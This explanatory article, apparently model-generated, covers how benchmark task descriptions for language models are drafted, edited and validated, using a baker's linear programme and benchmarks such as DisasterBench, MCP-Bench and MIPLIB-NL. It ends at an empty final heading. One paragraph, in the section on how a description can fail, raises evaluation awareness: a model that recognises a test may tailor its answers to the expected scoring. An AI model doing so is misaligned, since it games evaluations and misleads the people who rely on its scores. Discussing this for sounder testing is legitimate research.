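# Writing natural task descriptions for testing language models, with people and models working together

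## What a task description is and who writes it

A benchmark for a language-model system is a collection of tasks and a rule for scoring the system's work on them. The system receives each task as text, called the task description, which may be a one-line question, a bug report or several paragraphs of instructions. Benchmark builders often want this text to read as if a real user had written it, because they hope the score will predict how the system performs for real users. But real requests rarely come with a correct answer, so many builders start from something formal that has one, such as a database query or a sequence of tool calls. A language model, a person or both working together then turn it into a task description.

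### The parts of a benchmark item

Suppose a baker has 20 kg of flour and 700 minutes of oven time. A loaf takes 0.5 kg of flour and 10 minutes and earns £2. A cake takes 0.25 kg and 20 minutes and earns £3. How many of each should the baker make? With x for the number of loaves and y for the number of cakes, the question becomes a linear programme, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under limits that are themselves weighted sums:

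- maximise 2x + 3y (pounds)
- subject to 0.5x + 0.25y ≤ 20 (kilograms of flour)
- and 10x + 20y ≤ 700 (minutes of oven time)
- with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Multiplying the flour limit by 4 gives 2x + y ≤ 80, and dividing the oven limit by 10 gives x + 2y ≤ 70. Flour and oven time run out together at x = 30 and y = 20, a plan that earns £60 from loaves and £60 from cakes, £120 in all. To check that nothing beats it, add one third of the simplified flour limit to four thirds of the simplified oven limit. The left side comes to exactly 2x + 3y and the right side to 80/3 + 280/3 = 120, so no plan can earn more than £120. Only a plan that uses up both the flour and the oven time reaches that figure, so 30 loaves and 20 cakes is the single best answer. (Loaves alone would earn £80, cakes alone £105.)

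A benchmark item made from this problem has four parts. The linear programme is the hidden specification, the formal object behind the task, which the tested system does not see. The reference solution, the answer that the benchmark's authors hold to be correct, is 30 loaves and 20 cakes. The grader is whatever decides whether the system's output counts as correct: here a few lines of code would do, though in other benchmarks it is a language model or a person. The remaining part is the task description. A templated description, made by putting values into the slots of fixed sentences, might run:

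> A bakery produces loaves and cakes. Each loaf requires 0.5 kg of flour and 10 minutes of oven time and earns a profit of £2. Each cake requires 0.25 kg of flour and 20 minutes of oven time and earns a profit of £3. The bakery has 20 kg of flour and 700 minutes of oven time. How many loaves and how many cakes should the bakery produce to maximise its profit?

A natural description is worded as a real user would word the request, whoever in fact wrote it:

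> planning tomorrow's bake. got 20 kilos of flour and the oven for 700 minutes, only fits one thing at a time. a loaf is half a kilo and 10 mins and I make £2 on it, cakes are 250g, 20 mins, £3. everything sells. what do I make to earn the most?

Both versions have the same numbers and the same best plan, so they are paired variants, which are wordings of one task that share a reference solution and a grader. The natural version includes two facts that the template omits: the oven holds one item at a time, and everything sells. Anyone used to textbook problems assumes both without thinking, but a person helping an actual baker would have to ask.

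Shop problems like this are a standard test of whether models can translate prose into mathematics. *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models from Problem Descriptions* (2022) pairs sentences about bicycle shops and ice cream bars with the constraints they express. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) presents a similar problem, about a maker of colour and black-and-white printers, with its linear programme.

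The same four parts appear in larger benchmarks. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can plan disaster-response work, such as flood prediction and damage assessment, with 26 specialised tools. The hidden specification is a workflow of one to nine tool calls that specifies each call's inputs and which earlier calls it depends on. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted a description of each workflow, and annotators who knew remote sensing and disaster management checked in two rounds that it matched the workflow. The tested model reads the description and the tools' specifications and writes a plan. The grader accepts the plan only if every step matches the corresponding step of the reference, so one wrong parameter fails the whole task.

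*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software deployments, has a looser grader. The agent sees a ticket phrased as a request from a client's engineers. It does not see the checks on how the deployed system behaves, the reference solution, or a second solution that works by a different mechanism. Both solutions must pass the checks, which guards against checks that accept only the author's approach.

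How much a description has to contain depends on the grader. For exact matching, the description must lead to only one plan. Checks on behaviour can accept many solutions, but the description still has to mention whatever the checks examine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from January 2026, gives the general rule that everything the grader checks should be clear from the description. The guide also recommends a reference solution for each task, because an output that passes every grader proves that the task is solvable.

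In conversational benchmarks, the description may arrive in pieces. A language model called a user simulator plays the user, following a script and revealing the request over several turns. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes the script used in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It contains the reason for the call, instructions on how to behave, and what the customer does and does not know. The same file also specifies the intended resolution, so a person given it verbatim would learn the solution. The study therefore needed a new text before people could take the simulator's place.

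### Why the wording changes what a score means

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define task validity as the condition that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability under test. They distinguish this from outcome validity, which holds when the grader's verdict correctly indicates success. A careless description can make a task invalid by including a hint that lets an agent without the capability succeed, or by omitting a fact that a capable agent needs. A task can be valid in this sense and still be far from real-world practice. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the psychology term "ecological validity" for a test's relevance to real-world settings.

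Wording can matter even when a description is complete and free of hints. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had one model reword problems from three standard tests and a second model discard every rewording that changed the correct answer, which left about twenty rewordings per problem on average. Eight openly available models of modest size then answered all the remaining rewordings. Phi-4, one of the strongest of the eight, solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in the original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording, and 38.2% in every wording.

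The last figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that failed each rewording independently 4% of the time would pass all twenty on only 44% of problems. The study also relied on a model to confirm that the rewordings preserved the answer, and did not measure how well that model agreed with people. Still, 93.4% is one value from a wide range, and it depended on how the problems happened to be phrased originally. Comparisons between models seem more reliable. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy but left the ranking of models largely unchanged. Both studies reworded questions without removing information, which is a milder change than replacing a textbook problem with what a hurried user would type.

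Researchers can study that larger change with paired variants. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) contains 381 families of programming tasks. The variants in each family share one accepted patch and differ only in the information they include and their writing style. A collection of real requests cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the task, the code and the difficulty also vary between requests.

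### Where the text comes from

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 43.3% included new items written by hand, 42.6% reused earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31.2% included items generated with language models. Only a third of the benchmarks used a single source. Task descriptions have four possible origins, which can be combined. In the table, "label" means the answer or category that the benchmark attaches to the item.

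| Origin of the text | Realism | Control over content | Cost | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested from users | High, for the setting it came from | Low | Low to collect, more to sort | Low, unless an answer exists elsewhere |
| Written by people on request | Often high | High | Highest | High, if an expert also supplies the answer |
| Templated | Low | Highest | Low per item once the templates exist | Highest |
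| Model-drafted | Varies with instructions and examples | High | Low to draft, more to check | High only if the draft is faithful |

Harvested text is text that people wrote for their own purposes. SWE-bench, for example, takes its descriptions from bug reports and feature requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the developers' eventual fix supplies the answer. Most chat messages don't come with an answer. Test builders are also limited to the messages that have been collected. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that matched the 2,087 work activities in a US government classification. They found at least 50 usable requests for 143 activities, or 6.9%, and estimated that a search some 300 times as expensive would reach 38.6% at most. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated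 or fully synthetic?*, had the same problem in a study of political prompts. The available logs contained four messages about the recent conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, because most of the logging had stopped before the conflict began.

People who write on request can fill such gaps, but this is expensive. Wan and colleagues estimate that the queries in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from workers in 44 occupations, cost more than $500,000. Their own model-generated queries for the same occupations cost under $1,000. They concede that GDPval's queries are better, since they are closer to the finished documents that jobs require and harder for frontier systems. People who write on request are also imagining a need rather than having one, so even an expert's text may differ from what the same expert would type at work.

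Task descriptions made from templates are less realistic, but their builders can be more certain about the facts in them. In Qi, Zhang and colleagues' *TREK* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, a script fills fixed sentences with values from an invented but consistent database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. Because the builders control every record, they know which 267 of the 800 trips are impossible, and every task has a reference answer that earns full marks from the grader. OVERNIGHT, an early pipeline for database questions, also began from templated text. Builders can be certain of the values they insert, but not of how readers will interpret the surrounding words. Chalkidis found that annotators read a supposedly neutral phrase about "the severity of" climate change as taking a side.

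A description is model-drafted if a language model writes the first version from a specification or source, whether or not people edit it afterwards. *OptMATH* (2025) uses a model to draft problems like the baker's, with instructions to include every constraint and avoid mathematical notation. The specification's correct answer also holds for the description, provided the model has not omitted or added anything. In *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, a survey of benchmarks for robots and simulated bodies, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that a fluent instruction may refer to an object that is absent or an action the robot cannot perform. They conclude that automation shifts work from writing to validation more than it reduces the total.

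Published prices support this. A candidate task for *EnactToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other agents' beliefs, cost $0.74 to generate, but the filters rejected so many candidates that each accepted task cost $9.70. *A2RBench* (2026) reports a far lower cost of $0.016 per abstract puzzle, compared with $8 to $50 for a problem written by a person. The range for people is a guess based on an assumed wage of $50 an hour. The $0.016 is an average over 1,054 puzzles, although generating and verifying each seed puzzle cost $0.19. All these figures cover whole items, not just their wording.

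Many pipelines draw their task descriptions from more than one kind of source. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, gives a model a specification of the facts, a template and values for the template's slots, and asks it to write the finished task. For *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, the builders derive some tasks from real artefacts, work out the original context of each one and rewrite it as a short, colloquial request. They write other tasks, including the office tasks, directly from business scenarios in the same voice. The benchmark includes no raw user prompts, which protects privacy but makes its realism depend on the writer's skill.

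### Three ways a description can fail

A description can give away too much, whatever its origin. If the baker adds "I was thinking 30 loaves and 20 cakes", the text contains the reference solution, which is called answer leakage. If the baker instead asks for the plan that uses up all the flour and all the oven time, the system only has to solve two equations and no longer has to weigh one product against the other, which was the hard part. This is called structure leakage, because the text reveals the form of the hidden specification. In other benchmarks, the revealing detail may be a tool's name, the order of the steps or the name of a database column.

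A description can also be underspecified, meaning that it lacks information needed to reach the output that the grader accepts. If it omits the 20 kg of flour, for example, the best plan under the oven limit alone is 70 loaves for £140. A system that gives this answer has reasoned correctly from the description, but the grader will mark it wrong.

Finally, a description can be complete and discreet but still be unlike anything users write. The score then measures performance on text the system will rarely receive. Another concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. Chalkidis argues that a model that recognises a test may tailor its answers to how it expects to be scored, though his study shows only that models can identify templated prompts, not that they behave differently on them.

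Fixing one of these faults can cause another. Real users leave things out, so a faithful imitation of their requests will often be underspecified, but a builder who adds every missing fact makes the request read more like a textbook exercise. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* deliberately keeps its requests underspecified. To allow for this, its grader uses task-specific checks and rubrics and does not require a match with one reference implementation.

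## Drafting a description from a hidden specification

Writing a task description from a hidden specification usually takes six steps: build a pool of parts such as tools or constraints, sample a valid combination, prompt a model to describe the goal that combination serves, filter the drafts, pass the remaining ones to people, and fix the reference solution. Benchmarks differ in the order of these steps, and some skip one or two. The order matters because a check can only catch mistakes made before it.

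### The steps in DisasterBench

DisasterBench, the test of disaster-response planning, follows this sequence closely. To build the pool, Chen and colleagues had a language model screen published AI models by title, abstract and code repository. A candidate needed a use in disaster response, clearly defined inputs and outputs, and working code or weights. After the team made further checks by hand, the pool held 26 tools. Many do nearly the same job. For example, one detects objects in fog and another in low light, and one finds anomalies in forests and another in cities. The overlap is deliberate because the benchmark tests whether a model can choose between similar tools. The overlap also makes drafting harder, because a description that is slightly vague about the conditions will fit two tools.

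Experts then defined 81 permitted dependencies. Each links a tool to a type of data, and together they determine what can feed into what. The smallest group, with seven, covers floods. A forecasting tool produces predicted rainfall, a converter changes its format, a flood model turns it into water depths, and a final tool turns the depths into traffic speeds. The other groups cover changes in images over time, image reconstruction and perception in bad weather.

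Each workflow is a route through this network. Of the 233 tasks, 35 use a single tool, 166 are chains and 32 branch. The average length is 2.53 steps. The longest workflow has nine steps, but only three workflows have more than four.

For the draft, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the complete workflow, tool names included, and asked for one paragraph that a practitioner might submit to a planning system. The paragraph had to describe the goal and the disaster, and to give the paths of the input files. It could not mention tools, the number or order of steps, intermediate data or dependencies. It was supposed to read like the words of someone who knows what outcome they want but not how to get it. For the flood workflow, a draft that follows these rules might run:

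> Heavy rain is moving towards the city this evening. Using the radar data in /data/radar_0612.npy, estimate how fast traffic will be able to move on the roads that flood.

The tested model has to work out from the tool specifications that it needs a rainfall forecast, a format conversion and a map of water depths before it can estimate speeds. The description includes the file path because the grader compares inputs exactly and no model could guess the path. But a path can also hint at which tool to use. A file called foggy_street.png would point to the fog tool almost as clearly as the tool's name would.

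It seems fragile to show the drafter the whole workflow and then forbid it to mention most of it. A drafter that saw only the starting files and the final output could not leak the tools used in between. But it might describe a goal that a different workflow would achieve better, and the exact-match grader would then reject a good plan.

DisasterBench relies on two rounds of human review to catch leaks. The annotators compared each description with its workflow, and checked that the description gave away no tool names or intermediate data and that the workflow obeyed the permitted dependencies. They revised or discarded unclear cases. Chen and colleagues do not report how many drafts failed, so it is hard to tell how often GPT-4o broke its instructions. The workflow that the annotators approve becomes the reference solution. The basic prompt for the tested models includes a rule to use as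 few tools as possible, which excludes some alternative plans.

### What the scores and baselines show

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models in spring 2026, each with five prompting methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, matching the reference on 73.39% of tasks when it generated several candidate plans and chose between them. GPT-5.4 scored 65.67% with its best method, and the small Ministral-3B scored 3.86% with its worst. Gemini was almost perfect on single-step tasks but scored only 53–61% on four-step tasks.

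Across all models and methods, 48.8% of failed plans first went wrong by choosing a different tool from the reference, 35.8% by getting an input, output or dependency wrong, and most of the rest by adding steps. The descriptions may have caused some of these failures. If a description asks for a map of landslides "so that we understand the situation", a model could reasonably add a tool that describes the map in words, and the grader would count the extra step as an error. The annotators saw each description beside its workflow, so they had an easier task than a model that has to find the workflow from the description alone.

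The study also includes four baselines that use no language model:

| Baseline | What it receives | Correct tool sequence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | The list of tools | About 0% | 0% |
| Word matching | The description | 5.58% | 0% |
| Shortest path | The first tool, the last tool and the number of steps | 51.07% | 0% |
| Known tools, random inputs | The full tool sequence | 100% | 0% |

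A benchmark whose descriptions listed all the tools could still produce the zeros in the last column, so those zeros are not evidence that the descriptions leak nothing. The fourth baseline starts with every tool in the right order, which is the most a description could leak about the choice of tools, and it still scores 0% because it fills in the inputs at random. Chen and colleagues use the baselines to argue that choosing the right tools is not enough for a working plan, and the baselines are convincing evidence for that.

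The tool-sequence column is more informative about leakage. Word matching is the only baseline that uses the task description, and it picks the tools whose descriptions share the most distinctive words with it. It found the right sequence for 13 of the 233 tasks, which suggests that the drafts seldom repeat the tools' vocabulary closely enough to give away a whole workflow. It would miss a hint phrased in other words, such as "once the pictures are sharper". The shortest-path baseline recovered half of the sequences from their two ends and length, which gives a rough idea of how much a structural hint helps. Some of these matches were automatic, though, because the ends of a one- or two-step workflow are the whole sequence.

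### Writing the detail in, then taking it out

DisasterBench's drafter writes a description that doesn't reveal the specification in one step, whereas *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into two stages. MCP-Bench connects agents to 28 live servers, with 250 tools in total, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside software. OpenAI's o4-mini first analysed the tools for dependency chains, in which one tool's output can serve as the next tool's input, and wrote a detailed task from each analysis. An automatic filter scored the tasks for solvability and practical usefulness. The model then rewrote the passing tasks in conversational language, keeping the goal but removing the tool names and steps. Where a tool needs precise inputs, as in unit conversion, the rewrite had to preserve every number.

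People also checked that the tasks were realistic and that an agent could carry them out. The finished benchmark has 104 tasks, of which 56 use one server, 30 use two and 18 use three.

The two stages are useful because they preserve the detailed version as a record of what the task requires. But the filter comes before the rewrite, so only the human inspection could catch a fact that the rewrite loses. The thresholds also favour solvability over usefulness, requiring 9 out of 10 for the first but only 5 out of 10 for the second.

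In one published example, a user wants to plan a week of hiking and camping from Denver, and asks for park alerts, visitor-centre hours, campsites, events, a weather report every morning and night, hotels within 20 km, and the distance, driving time, elevation change and turn-by-turn directions for each leg. No tool name appears, and the tone is chatty ("no hand-wavy guesses"), but the rewrite kept the outline of the underlying tool chain. The user's requests correspond closely to the available tools, which include separate functions for alerts, visitor centres, campgrounds, events, elevation and directions.

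MCP-Bench has no single reference plan. Code checks whether the tool calls are valid, and a judge model, again o4-mini by default, scores the rest. The agent can therefore take different routes to the goal, which suits a vague request. However, the judge is given the detailed version of the task and the dependency analysis, while the agent is given only the rewrite. If the rewrite dropped a requirement, the judge could still lower the agent's score for not meeting it.

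### Starting from problems that already exist

In both of these pipelines, a model invents the goal. Reverse construction starts with formal problems that somebody once needed to solve. *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIPLIB-NL, a benchmark built from MIPLIB 2017, a public library of mixed-integer linear programmes. These are problems like the baker's in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Practitioners submitted them to the library as tests for solver software, so each is a file of algebra with no proper description in words.

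The files can be very large. Of the 223 problems in MIPLIB-NL, 84 have at least 10,000 variables and constraints. A simple rule, such as "no warehouse may ship more than it holds in any week", becomes thousands of rows, one for each warehouse in each week, and nothing in the file marks them as one rule.

Li and colleagues therefore gave the language model very little to do. Experts worked out the rules behind the rows from variable names, repeated coefficients, the library's notes and any original papers they could find. They then wrote a fixed text, called a blueprint, containing a clause for every family of constraints, a statement of the objective and references to the data files that hold the numbers. A model could polish the wording but not add variables or constraints, invent coefficients or change the references. A small minority of problems, many of them artificial, had no clear origin,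 so the experts chose a plausible setting for them.

To test each description, the team gave it to several models along with the data and let each model try up to eight times to rebuild the problem. The description passed if at least one attempt produced the same solver result as the original. When every model failed, experts reviewed the item, corrected it if they found a fault, and in many cases guided a model to the right answer. If a model rebuilt the problem unaided, that is good evidence that the description is sufficient. Success with guidance is weaker evidence, because the experts clarified modelling assumptions that a tested system would have to work out without help.

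The finished problems were hard for the 14 systems in the study. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 39.05% on the first attempt. The average was 17.85%, compared with 78.78% on NL4Opt, an older collection of short word problems. Wording accounts for only a small part of this gap. Of the failures that Li and colleagues classified, 45.0% were programs that did not run and 48.3% were errors in the mathematical model, such as missing constraints.

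Reverse construction makes the problems realistic, but not necessarily the requests. The blueprint has to mention every group of variables and every family of constraints, so that it leaves no modelling decision to the reader. A logistics manager who could write such a text would have done much of the modelling already. The method also takes so much manual work that the team covered only a selection of the library's more than 1,300 problems. Some defects still remained. A later study, *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), used only 220 of the problems because it found three with empty data files. No model could have been rebuilt from those files, so either the validation missed the fault or it arose when the team released the data.

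### Recording why the answer is unique

In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the drafting model explain in writing why its task has only one correct answer. Their benchmark, RUT-Bench, tests agents in small simulated systems, such as a clinic's booking records. A model builds these systems from real user queries and fills them with fictional data. It then writes a blueprint for each task, with the user's request, a plan of tool calls and the expected result. Four further fields contain the reason only one answer is correct, the exact answer, the most natural fallback and the reason the fallback is worse.

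For the baker, the blueprint might record that baking 30 loaves and 20 cakes is the only plan that earns £120, and that the natural fallback of baking only cakes earns £105. Filling in these fields makes the drafter look for a rival answer before anyone writes the final text. A reviewer can also check a stated reason more easily than a bare answer.

Still, the reason is only a model's assertion. The pipeline replays the reference plan in the simulated system and confirms that it produces the expected result, which proves that the plan works but not that every other plan fails. This matters because the grader requires an agent to make the essential tool calls in a permitted order, as well as reach the right result. The instructions for classifying failed runs include the case of an agent that used "a semantically equivalent but unacceptable lookup tool", though such an agent may have done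 exactly what the user wanted.

Wrong tool sequences were the most common failure in the four models whose errors Yang and colleagues analysed. Many were real mistakes, such as changing a record before looking it up. Even when the simulated user was clear and cooperative, no model succeeded on more than 44.87% of tasks, and some of the failures may be due to the blueprint rather than the model.

In a separate step, a model turns the blueprint into the user's messages and assigns every tool call to one of them. Another model, which sees the blueprint and the reference plan, checks that the messages match the goal, that the agent can infer every value it needs, and that no internal names appear. Messages that fail are regenerated. The result is 234 base tasks in 59 simulated systems. Each task has one version with a cooperative user and six with a more difficult user, for 1,638 versions in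 total. When a task has several messages, they follow the order of the reference plan, so the conversation reveals some of the plan's structure.

### Where drafting breaks

A drafter always has to invent some details, because a workflow file doesn't include a storm, a city or a reason for the request. Most of these details are harmless. But if GPT-4o set a DisasterBench task "after dark" when the workflow uses the fog tool, the low-light tool would be the better choice, and a model that read the description carefully would lose marks for choosing it. The RUT-Bench blueprint limits this risk by allowing only people and objects that exist in the simulated records. MIPLIB-NL does so by fixing the content before a model works on the text, while DisasterBench relies on its reviewers to notice such errors.

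Unlikely goals are harder to prevent, because a valid combination of tools can still be useless. In one of the sample plans that Chen and colleagues show to the tested models, one tool generates an image from a text prompt and metadata, another removes the effects of bad weather from it, and two more count the people and detect objects in it. The inputs and outputs all fit together, but it is hard to imagine why a rescue team would count the people in a generated image, except in a training exercise. A drafter can only invent a plausible-sounding reason for such a workflow, so it is better to reject it before drafting starts, or to begin with real problems as Li and colleagues did.

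Lost constraints are harder to notice. Suppose the baker also has only 25 cake tins, and the draft leaves this out. The best plan is still 30 loaves and 20 cakes for £120, so a check that compares the solver's results will pass the faulty description. The check would catch the omission only if the numbers were different, for example if cakes sold for so much more that the best plan without the tin limit included 35 of them. MIPLIB-NL's automatic reconstruction test can miss omissions for the same reason, although its clause-by-clause blueprint makes them less likely.

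Other pipelines run a solver before the text is written or alongside it, but not on the text itself, so the solver can't detect omissions. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OPTSKILLS*, made 245 practice problems by writing 49 program templates and having a model give each one five business settings. A strict mapping preserves the roles when, for example, a machine in the template becomes an operating room in the story. The solver confirms that each set of numbers has a best answer but doesn't check the story, so the match between the story and the numbers depends on the mapping.

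Finally, a description written by a model may suit that model, or models in general. Yang and colleagues, the RUT-Bench team, acknowledge that model-written messages may lack the hesitations and odd turns of real conversation. In *From Informal to Formal*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe thousands of formal proofs and program specifications because writing the descriptions by hand was impractical. They then left OpenAI's models out of the evaluation to keep it fair.

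DisasterBench and MCP-Bench did not take this precaution, and their results don't show whether it was necessary. On DisasterBench, GPT-4o drafted the descriptions, but GPT-5.4 came well behind Gemini. On MCP-Bench, an OpenAI model was both drafter and judge, and OpenAI models took the top three places. However, GPT-4o came twelfth out of 20, and the leader, GPT-5, may simply have been the strongest model in the test. A direct test would have several models draft descriptions from the same specifications, then compare how each model performs on its own drafts and on the others'. Neither benchmark allows this comparison, because each used only one drafter.

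## What people do: write, edit and review

Nearly every pipeline described so far involves people, but people who "wrote" or "verified" the task descriptions may have done very different work. A person may write a description from scratch, write it with a model's suggestions in view, edit a model's draft, or only accept or reject the draft. These jobs differ in how much finished wording the person reads before choosing their own, which matters because people tend to stay close to the first suggestion they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

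| Job | What the person sees | Likely effect on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Write from scratch | Whatever conveys the task: a specification, examples or a situation | Terms carry over from that material |
| Write with suggestions | The same material and a model's proposed text | Some phrases and ideas carry over from the proposal |
| Edit a draft | A complete description | Errors go, but much of the style stays |
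| Accept or reject | A complete description, often beside the specification | None, apart from which drafts survive |

In the baker's case, a writer, an editor and a reviewer could all do their jobs well and still produce text that no baker would type. Someone who writes from the linear programme will probably ask for the plan that "maximises profit". Someone who edits the templated version may change "requires" to "takes" but keep the order of the facts. A reviewer who finds every number correct will pass the template unchanged.

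### Conveying a task through examples

A person who writes from scratch still has to learn what the task is, and may paraphrase the explanation if it is in prose. Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *STUDENTEVAL* by showing their writers no explanation. They asked 80 students from three US institutions, all of whom had completed one programming course, to describe short Python functions so that a model could write the code. For each problem, a student saw the function's first line, which contains its name and inputs, and a few example inputs with their correct outputs.

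The function "convert" turns the list 0, 1, 2, 3 into "ABCD", and turns 0, -1, 1, -1, 2 into the separate strings "A", "B" and "C". A student has to work out that each number stands for a letter and that -1 starts a new string. The examples contain no sentence to copy, so students have to describe the function in their own words. One student wrote about building an "ABC list" and looking up each letter by its position, and a model given this description wrote correct code 80% of the time. Another began "Assign a number from 0~25 to each alphabet", and that description never led to correct code.

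But a student may infer the wrong rule from examples, so two experienced teachers read the failed descriptions and removed 74 whose writers seemed to have misunderstood the problem. A function's name can also reveal the task. OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, wrote correct code from a function's first line alone only about 5% of the time on average, but 92.5% of the time for a function called "exp".

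After each attempt, Codex wrote the code, the platform ran the examples as tests, and the student saw the results and could try again. Many of the collection's 1,749 descriptions of 48 problems are therefore repairs to an earlier attempt. About 70% of first attempts failed, and final attempts were longer than first ones. First attempts are better evidence of what a beginner would naturally type, because later ones also reflect what the student had learned about Codex.

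The choice of writers seems to have changed the results. Two models from 2023, Phi-1 and the largest Code Llama, scored 51.2% and 53.3% on HumanEval, a standard set of problems with expert-written descriptions. On descriptions that students succeeded with after several tries, Phi-1's score fell to 36.4% and Code Llama's rose to 64.7%. The problems also differed, so wording may not explain the whole change.

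Functions suit this method because a few examples can show a simple rule. The baker's problem is harder to convey through examples. A writer could learn that 20 kg of flour and 700 minutes lead to 30 loaves and 20 cakes, and that half the supplies lead to half of each, and still not guess that the aim is to earn the most money. A price list, a stock sheet and an oven timetable would convey the facts without giving the writer any sentences, but the aim would still need a few words of explanation.

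Benchmark builders who pay strangers for natural wording also have to check that people write it themselves, since they may unknowingly be buying model drafts. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports running the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where researchers hire participants. Checks for language-model use flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing model-generated responses. Their most common clue was an AI-like style, which could lead them to discard a fluent person's work and keep model text that someone had made less polished.

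### Writing with suggestions in view

Builders can also offer the model's help openly. In 2021, before chatbots were widely used, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues tested what they called generative annotation assistants in *Models in the Loop*. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each in the text. In most conditions, they could ask a model to suggest a question, then approve, edit or reject it, or request another.

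The experiment had 20 conditions, each with 2,000 validated questions. In the "standard" conditions, workers wrote questions. In the "adversarial" ones, a second model tried to answer each question, and workers earned a bonus when it failed. Bartolo and colleagues also varied the assistant's training data and the order in which it offered its questions. It could begin with the questions it rated most likely, those the answering model did worst on, or those the answering model had the lowest confidence on. In six conditions, the assistant also suggested answers.

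| Condition | Median seconds per question | Valid questions that fooled the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% |
| Standard, likeliest suggestions first | 37.5 | 0.62% |
| Standard, hardest suggestions first | 55.6 | 4.02% |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% |
| Adversarial, suggested questions (9 conditions) | 53.6–72.1 | 2.25–6.30% |
| Adversarial, suggested questions and answers (6 conditions) | 38.5–57.6 | 2.90–9.53% |

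In ordinary question writing, the assistant cut the time needed by a third when it suggested its most likely questions. In adversarial writing, where workers try to fool the answering model, it clearly reduced the time only when it also suggested answers, which made the job close to reviewing. Much of the questions' difficulty also seems to have come from the assistant. Workers who had no reason to fool the answering model, but who saw the hardest suggestions first, fooled it more than twice as often as unassisted workers who were paid to try.

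The effect on trained models was mixed. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new question-answering model on each set of questions and scored it by how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. The fastest condition with suggested answers gave the best results on the two hardest tests, 6.1 and 3.8 points above unassisted adversarial writing. But on a broad collection of other question sets, it scored 2.9 points below unassisted writing, which no assisted condition matched.

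These questions were meant for training. If benchmark builders choose difficult suggestions because one model fails on them, the test is biased against that model. The experiment didn't measure how much of the suggested wording workers kept. When the assistant offered only questions, workers requested an average of 0.73 suggestions per question, so they must have written at least 27% of those questions without any suggestion.

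Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how much people's writing overlapped with a model's text. They had 47 people write two short pieces about an O. Henry story, with a model's help on at least one. The help was a finished answer for the analytical piece, and a set of key points and a proposed structure for the creative piece. Because two people writing about the same story will share some words anyway, they compared every response with the model's text, including responses from people who had never seen it. People who saw the finished answer wrote text that was closer to it in wording and tone.

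This suggests that a builder should give writers the necessary facts as notes and not show them finished sentences. The evidence for notes is weak, however, because the two kinds of help came with different writing tasks. It is also hard to control what writers see. Welzel and Vincent told participants not to use other language models, but excluded seven of the original 54 for apparently doing so.

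### Editing a draft

People usually compromise between cost and realism by editing a model's text, on the assumption that they can make it sound human. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested a more demanding task, in which people edited a model's text to sound like their own writing. The 81 participants chose kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. For some pieces, they listed the details they wanted and wrote the text themselves. For others, OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the text from their details and they edited it.

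Baumler and colleagues used a model trained to recognise authors by their style to compare the texts. Editing made the drafts sound more human in general and more like the particular editor. But the edited texts were still much closer in style to model-written text than to the editor's unassisted writing. They were also less varied as a group. On average, a person's edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled that person's unassisted writing.

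Participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the texts they wrote without help. A benchmark builder therefore can't establish that a description sounds natural by asking the person who edited it. The problem may well be worse in benchmarks, where editors usually have to fix errors and have little reason to change a correct sentence. But a two-line request leaves less room for a model's style than a wedding vow does, and no one in this study edited requests.

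The stage at which people take part also affects how varied the texts are. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes stories produced in four steps: planning, writing, review and revision. Stories that people wrote from a model's plan were less varied than stories that began with a person's plan. When people only reviewed a draft, their comments barely changed the variety of the stories, because a model made the revisions and the wording became uniform again. People who revised the drafts themselves dropped or transformed many of the ideas and expressions. If the same is true of task descriptions, people would add more variety by choosing the situation or rewriting the text than by sending comments to a model.

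### Accepting or rejecting

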